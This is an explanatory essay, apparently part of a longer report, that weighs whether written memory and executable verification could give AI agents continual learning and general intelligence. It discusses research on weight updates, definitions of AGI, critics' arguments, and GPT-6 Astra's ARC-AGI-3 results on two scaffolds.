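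Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) had a model with three billion weights continue its next-token training on a text as it read it. Its predictions improved with longer texts as much as a standard model's did, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. The standard model was much better at finding one exact detail in a long text. Such experiments test learning within a single text. If the system discards the updated weights afterwards, it retains no more in the next session than an agent whose context window has been cleared.

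Nested learning, which Google published in November 2025, lets different parts of a network change at different speeds. Fast parts adjust to the immediate context, slower parts pick up lasting patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change, which is meant to protect older knowledge. IBM reports that Google's prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard model and several alternatives, and also did well at finding facts in long texts. But Hope had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google didn't test whether it could learn new skills in realistic work. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes the model forget a little less. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, also doubted it would be enough.

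In self-generated fine-tuning, the model writes its own training material. SEAL, by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), gives the model a passage and has it write out the passage's implications. The model trains on this text, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing text that leads to better answers. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage itself and 47.0% after training on SEAL's text. But as it trained on more passages one after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

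SEAL's training material is a set of notes, so written memory can be a first step towards changed weights. An agent could keep its records as text and train on the lessons that have proved useful many times. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes a possible end point in which a workplace agent's weights change every night. But models currently need far more data to learn than people do. By Patel's estimate, a person meets about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A few dozen corrections from one employer may therefore barely affect the weights, although the same corrections can change the model's behaviour at once if they are in its context window.

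### The cost of separate weights for each user

If each user's agent learns by changing its weights, the provider has to store a different set of weights for each user. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so full copies for a million users would take up a million terabytes. Running them would be a bigger problem. Today a provider can load one set of weights and use it to answer many users' requests together, but with full copies each server could answer only the users whose weights it had loaded.

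Adapters greatly reduce the number of weights to train and store. For a square block of d × d weights, LoRA trains two thin blocks of d × r and r × d. With d = 8,192 and r = 16, that is about 262,000 weights instead of 67 million, or 0.4%. The saving comes from limiting how much each adapter can change the model. At 100 megabytes per adapter, a million users would need 100 terabytes, and they could all share the same base model.

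Learning through weight changes takes storage and also makes facts hard to remove. A user can delete an old address from a file of notes, but nobody can identify the weights that hold it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) cites this difficulty and the risk of making an agent's own errors permanent in arguing that agents can learn through their memory while the base model stays intact. It also concedes that knowledge in the weights needs no retrieval and may carry over better to new cases, and that an agent may never retrieve an old note if others always match better.

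A provider also couldn't test a million diverging models the way it tests one. Gabe Goodhart of IBM warns that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users. Transformer reports a related point from the computer scientist Yejin Choi, that safety tests done before deployment may no longer be valid if a model keeps learning afterward. Notes change behaviour too, but a developer can delete them all to restore the tested model. The same is true of adapters if the base model stays frozen.

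### What would settle the question

A fair test would give one model the same long job under several conditions. Suppose an agent edits videos for one channel for six months. One version starts fresh each time, another keeps full records and notes, a third updates an adapter from the same experience, and a fourth does both. All four get the same amount of compute, and the channel's owner judges their edits without knowing which version made them. A human editor who starts on the same day provides the comparison Patel has in mind.

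Written memory would be enough for this job if the version with notes kept improving as long as the adapter version and the human editor did, and finished about as good as both. If it levelled off while the adapter version kept improving without losing its old abilities, written memory would not be enough. Repeating the test in other kinds of work would show how far the result extends, and would matter most for skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising macrophages on one laboratory's slides.

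A plateau alone wouldn't prove Patel right, because the agent might have written bad notes. The researchers should also give it the best notes an expert can write. The poker task in Continual Learning Bench would suit this test. Sonnet 4.6 won 2.83 big blinds per hand with experience, while a player who knew each opponent's strategy would win about 9.49. If a written description of those strategies brought the model close to 9.49, the necessary knowledge can be written down, and the agent had failed to discover it or record it. If the model still won about three, while a copy trained on the same opponents won nine, part of the skill would have to be learned by changing the weights.

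## Would both additions be enough for general intelligence?

Even if written notes could do everything that updating a model's weights can, an agent with good memory and verification might still fall short of general intelligence for other reasons. How far short depends on how general intelligence is defined, and people who disagree about whether such an agent would qualify often define it differently.

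### Definitions by work, by ability and by learning

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system can meet this definition regardless of how it does the work or whether it learned on the job, but it has to be dependable, because few employers would give a job to an agent that gets it right only on most days. Memory and verification are both meant to make agents more dependable.

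*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) assesses whether a system matches a well-educated adult in ten groups of abilities, taken from a theory behind many human intelligence tests. Each group is worth ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories. The paper doesn't accept a long context window as a substitute for long-term memory, and suggests something like an adapter that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

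Even if an external memory earned full marks for storage, and verification removed every error GPT-5 made in recalling what it knows, GPT-5 would gain ten points for storage and six for retrieval, for a total of 73. Most of the remaining shortfall was in working memory, vision, hearing and speed, where neither addition helps much. By this definition, the two additions would not have been enough for GPT-5, although later models may have closed some of the other gaps.

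The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The idea comes from François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. On this view, a memory full of solutions to familiar tasks makes an agent more intelligent only if it helps the agent learn an unfamiliar task quickly.

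### Herd's case that the missing parts are easy to add

Seth Herd, a cognitive scientist, has argued since 2023 that language models mainly lack episodic memory and executive function, the ability to set goals and keep one's work directed at them. His 2024 post *Real AGI* gives a longer list of missing abilities, which includes reasoning, reflection, autonomy and learning. He expects each to be easy to add compared with building the language model, because the model can already perform most of what each requires, as when it reflects by applying its abilities to its own thinking. He also expects the abilities to strengthen one another, since an agent can store the results of slow reasoning and use stored strategies to reason faster.

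His first piece of evidence was OpenAI's o1, which had just shown that a model could answer more accurately by taking time to reason first. Most leading models now do this, so that part of the forecast has been right so far.

Herd's account of learning supports adding more than written memory and executable checks. He counts at least four kinds of learning in people and finds a rough equivalent of each for an agent. Working memory corresponds to the context window, episodic memory to stored text that the agent can search, the gradual learning of facts and habits to updating the weights, and learning from reward to reinforcement learning during use. He credited the agents of 2024 with "one and a fraction" of the four. An agent with written memory and executable checks still lacks the two kinds that change the weights.

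A commenter under the post objected that "agency is not sequence prediction + a few hacks". The commenter thought that the connections between the parts have to be learned, and that a single system trained as a whole may well succeed first. Another participant had worked on two large projects to connect such parts and called the work a nightmare, but expected it to get easier when one of the parts is a language model that can interpret the others' output. MERIT's hybrid memory is a small example of how hard it is to combine parts, since it handled changed facts worse than the fact store alone.

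### What Schuurmans proved

Dale Schuurmans gave the idea of adding memory a mathematical basis in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023). His proof uses a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a current state, and a table of rules. Each rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can run any program if someone writes it on the tape in the right form. Schuurmans chose one with 15 states and two symbols, whose table has at most 30 entries, and simulated it as follows:

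1. An external memory holds the tape, the position on it and the current state.
2. The scaffold puts the instructions for the current state into the context window, along with the symbol at the current position.
3. The language model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM, replies with the symbol to write, the direction and the next state.
4. A simple program copies the reply into memory and starts again.

With randomness switched off, the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so Schuurmans could check every case that could arise. The replies were all correct, which means the model and its outside memory can together compute anything a computer can, given unlimited memory, without any change to the model's weights. The outside memory is necessary because a model with a limited context window can respond to only a finite number of different inputs.

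The result refutes the claim that fixed weights put some computable task out of reach in principle, but it has no bearing on whether the agent can learn. In the proof, the model only looks up entries in a small table, which a few lines of ordinary code could also do, and somebody else has to write the program on the tape. If editing a video well is a computable task, a program for it exists, but an agent still has to find it. Trying programs one by one won't work, because there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

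The simulation is also extremely inefficient, because every elementary step takes a call to a large language model, and every call must be correct. If the model made one error per million steps on average, a million-step calculation would have only a 37% chance of coming out right.

### LeCun on errors, world models and planning

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has argued in talks since 2023 that systems that produce one token at a time can't be made reliable without a major redesign. He reasons that if each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. This is the p^n formula applied to tokens instead of steps, and it also leaves out the chance of recovering from an error.

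An agent that finds and repairs most of its errors in time can avoid the rise in failures that the formula predicts for longer answers. MAKER's run of more than a million correct moves is the most extreme example. The formula also fits poorly with how models perform on their own. A model that writes correct 10,000-token solutions nine times out of ten would need an error rate e of about one in 100,000 per token. Either models are now that accurate or they recover from many of their mistakes, and neither is compatible with LeCun's argument. The argument is still strong when the agent has misunderstood the task, because the agent's checks may then contain the same misunderstanding.

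LeCun's other objection, which doesn't depend on that formula, is to putting a next-token predictor at the centre of an agent. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a world model that predicts the consequences of actions. It would predict them in abstract terms, for example that a cup pushed off a table will fall, without working out every pixel of the scene. The agent would then search for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome. His design also includes a memory and a module that scores outcomes, so he agrees that an agent needs something like both additions.

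Accurate predictions are weak evidence of an accurate world model, although some argue that predicting text well forces a network to model whatever the text is about. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) by training a network on taxi routes in New York. Its directions were almost always valid, but the street map implied by its answers contained many roads that don't exist, and it performed badly when detours were needed.

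Executable checks can spare an agent from having to predict the result of an action, because it can try the action in a simulator or test environment and observe what happens. A coding agent, for example, can run the build to find out whether more database connections will crash it. Nobody has a comparable test environment for dismissing a supplier or reorganising a department, so for those decisions the agent depends on whatever world model the predictor has.

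### Marcus on reliability and symbols

Gary Marcus, also a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks handle cases that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on others. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) argues for hybrid systems that combine networks with explicit symbols, rules and stored knowledge. In 2025 he cited *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study in which reasoning models' accuracy on the Towers of Hanoi collapsed as the number of disks grew, although a short program can solve the puzzle at any size.

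MAKER's later run on the same puzzle shows that models can carry out a long procedure. The researchers supplied that procedure, so the run doesn't show that a model could have found it. An agent that can run code could solve the puzzle more easily by writing a short program.

Marcus can count agents with executable verification as support for his position, because they already combine a neural network with tools that work on explicit symbols and rules, such as compilers, databases, test suites and proof checkers. In 2025 he wrote that models which call a code interpreter had accidentally vindicated him. He and the proponents of the two additions therefore agree on much of what to build, but they disagree on whether the symbolic part can remain a tool outside the network. Rabanser and colleagues also found that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability,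 which further supports him.

### Work without a check, and the limits of more checking

For much valuable work, nobody can write a program to check whether the results are good. People also do most of their work without such a program, relying instead on judgment, colleagues and seeing what happens later. Since all these definitions use people as the standard of general intelligence, the lack of an executable check doesn't prove, as some critics claim, that verification can't lead to general intelligence. An agent could work the way people do, but its success would then be due mostly to the model's judgment.

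*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) proves a limit on how much an agent can gain by checking more often. Lu defines an agent's frontier as the set of tasks for which the verifier would accept some solution that the rules permit. The theorem concerns a randomized check that accepts each submission with probability either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. The scaffold runs the check N times, where N is odd, with fresh randomness each time, and takes the majority result.

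The majority can be wrong only if the share of acceptances differs from its expected value by at least 1/6. A standard inequality puts the chance of this at no more than

e^(−2N(1/6)²) = e^(−N/18),

so 83 runs are enough to bring the error below 1%. The submissions that a single run would probably accept are the same ones that the majority accepts almost every time. The verdict has become more reliable, and the frontier is where it was.

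Lu illustrates the difference between better search and a wider frontier with small programs whose inputs are each 0 or 1. The simplest case has four inputs. Two lower gates each combine two of them, and a top gate combines the results. Each gate is AND, OR or XOR (which gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1). The agent may change the lower gates, but the top gate is fixed as AND. The task is to output 1 whenever the first two inputs are both 1 or the last two are both 1.

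The program should output 1 for the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, so both lower gates have to pass a 1 to the top gate. But one of them receives 0 and 0, and all three kinds of gate output 0 for those inputs. So no permitted program can do the task, however well the agent searches and however often it checks. If the agent were allowed to change the top gate, the task would be easy.

A larger version has eight inputs and 2,187 possible targets when the agent may change every gate. An agent that tried programs in a fixed order needed an average of 1,094 verifier calls to succeed, while one that used the verifier's counterexamples to rule out candidates needed 10.4. Both could reach all 2,187 targets, so the feedback greatly reduced the number of calls but did not let the agent reach any more targets. The reduction in computation was smaller, because ruling out candidates also takes computation.

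The scheme also covers something like memory. Lu's agent could reach three targets when it could change only one lower gate by default. With all the permitted changes available by default, it could reach 81, the frontier under the old rules. A memory that keeps a permitted aid always available would work the same way.

Lu's experiment used no neural network, and its permissions were deliberately narrow. A coding agent that may write any program has such a wide frontier that permissions will rarely stop it. A more serious limit is that the verifier can miss errors its tests don't cover. If the tests for the date function never try 29 February, running them 83 times won't reveal an error on that date. The theorem also requires independent repetitions, but judge models share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Repetition also doesn't show that accepted work is correct, which needs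 a separate argument.

An agent can certify a wider range of work only if somebody writes a new test or grants a new permission. If agents can extend their own checks and show that the extensions are sound, Lu's theorem is no obstacle to general intelligence. Otherwise, agents depend on people to widen the range of work they can certify.

### GPT-6 Astra on two scaffolds

The most direct test of these positions so far came from ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. In the earlier ARC puzzles, solvers could use the example grids to check their work. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the refinement loop, which repeatedly improves a solution to one puzzle using feedback, as the defining theme of that year's work. ARC-AGI-3 instead consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to explore, infer the rules and discover the goal.

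The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each level earns (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%. A score of 62.7% could therefore come from an agent that completed every level but took 26% more actions than the baseline on each, so it isn't the share of games solved.

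ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a private set of games, using two scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, Astra decides which visible notes to carry forward during a game. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

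| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra on the Provider Adapter, with reasoning switched off, beat its best result on the standard scaffold by 34 points. If that setting leaves little reasoning to preserve, most of this gain must come from how the adapter handles the history. ARC Prize didn't publish a test of each feature alone.

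OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found a similar effect with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and its oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. Preserving the reasoning and summarising the old history raised its score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

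Both the model and the scaffold raised scores, and a rough comparison suggests that the model mattered more. On the hidden games with the standard scaffold, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra raised the score by 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. A scaffold with better context management added 25 points for Sol on the public games and 37 for Astra on the hidden ones.

Other scaffolds have raised the scores of weaker models by more. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 on the company's own product, compared with an official score of 30.16%. TNW reports that Opus 5 also cleared every level on a scaffold built by Nvidia. Such results are hard to interpret if the scaffold contains knowledge about the games. In an earlier test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made scaffold scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar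 one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet therefore rules out scaffolds made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use.

### What each side can claim from the result

Herd's side can point out that a change in what the model remembered raised Astra's score from partial to nearly perfect. On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game efficiently from its context alone. OpenAI estimates that the average person tested by ARC Prize would score 48% on the public games. Even Astra's 62.7% may therefore be above the human average, although it comes from different games.

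But both scaffolds preserve information within a game, so neither score shows whether an agent can build up experience over months, the problem that concerns Patel and Sutskever. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* comes closer, since notes written by GPT-5.6 raised a small Gemini model's score from 37.33 to 96.42, though Agno was testing its own product. If the notes described the same games that the small model then played, the model was following a solution, and the result doesn't show whether it can learn new skills.

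The result is some evidence against LeCun's view, because Astra inferred the rules of unfamiliar worlds and planned in them without the architecture he considers necessary. He could reply that the games are far smaller than the physical world. ARC Prize stresses that the games' rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended.

Marcus can cite the way Astra played in support of his view. Its notes recorded objects, coordinates and planned moves in a shorthand that ARC Prize compares to algebra. On another scaffold, where Astra could run code, it wrote maze solvers and planners for individual games. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what it saw, which gave it an executable check of its own. The symbols helped, as Marcus would expect, but the model devised them itself. It could build the check because the game immediately shows the result of every action and the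 level the agent has reached. Market analysis and legal advice provide no such feedback, so Astra's play does not answer the objection about work without a check.

Companies may also have trained their models for this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of similar games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse on a game that combined its rules in an unusual way. The same doubt could apply to later models, including Astra.

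By the definition based on efficient learning, Astra passed a hard but narrow test. It was less efficient in money than in actions. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, which is at least $170 per game if it used only the benchmark's 110 non-public games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also succeed on the standard scaffold. It doesn't call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

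Other models have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. It doesn't list the scaffold used for each score. Its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the result with the Provider Adapter, so the other high scores may also depend on their companies' context management. Either way, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models.

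Scores on tests of professional work have not risen as much. *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched Astra without publishing its result on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. TNW reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as the model it replaced. Astra did better on long knowledge work but worse on a benchmark weighted by economic value.

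GPT-6.2 Astra shows the same gap. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that in a test on real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts (its pass^5 score). If the attempts were independent, its average accuracy on a single attempt was between 62.5% and 91%.
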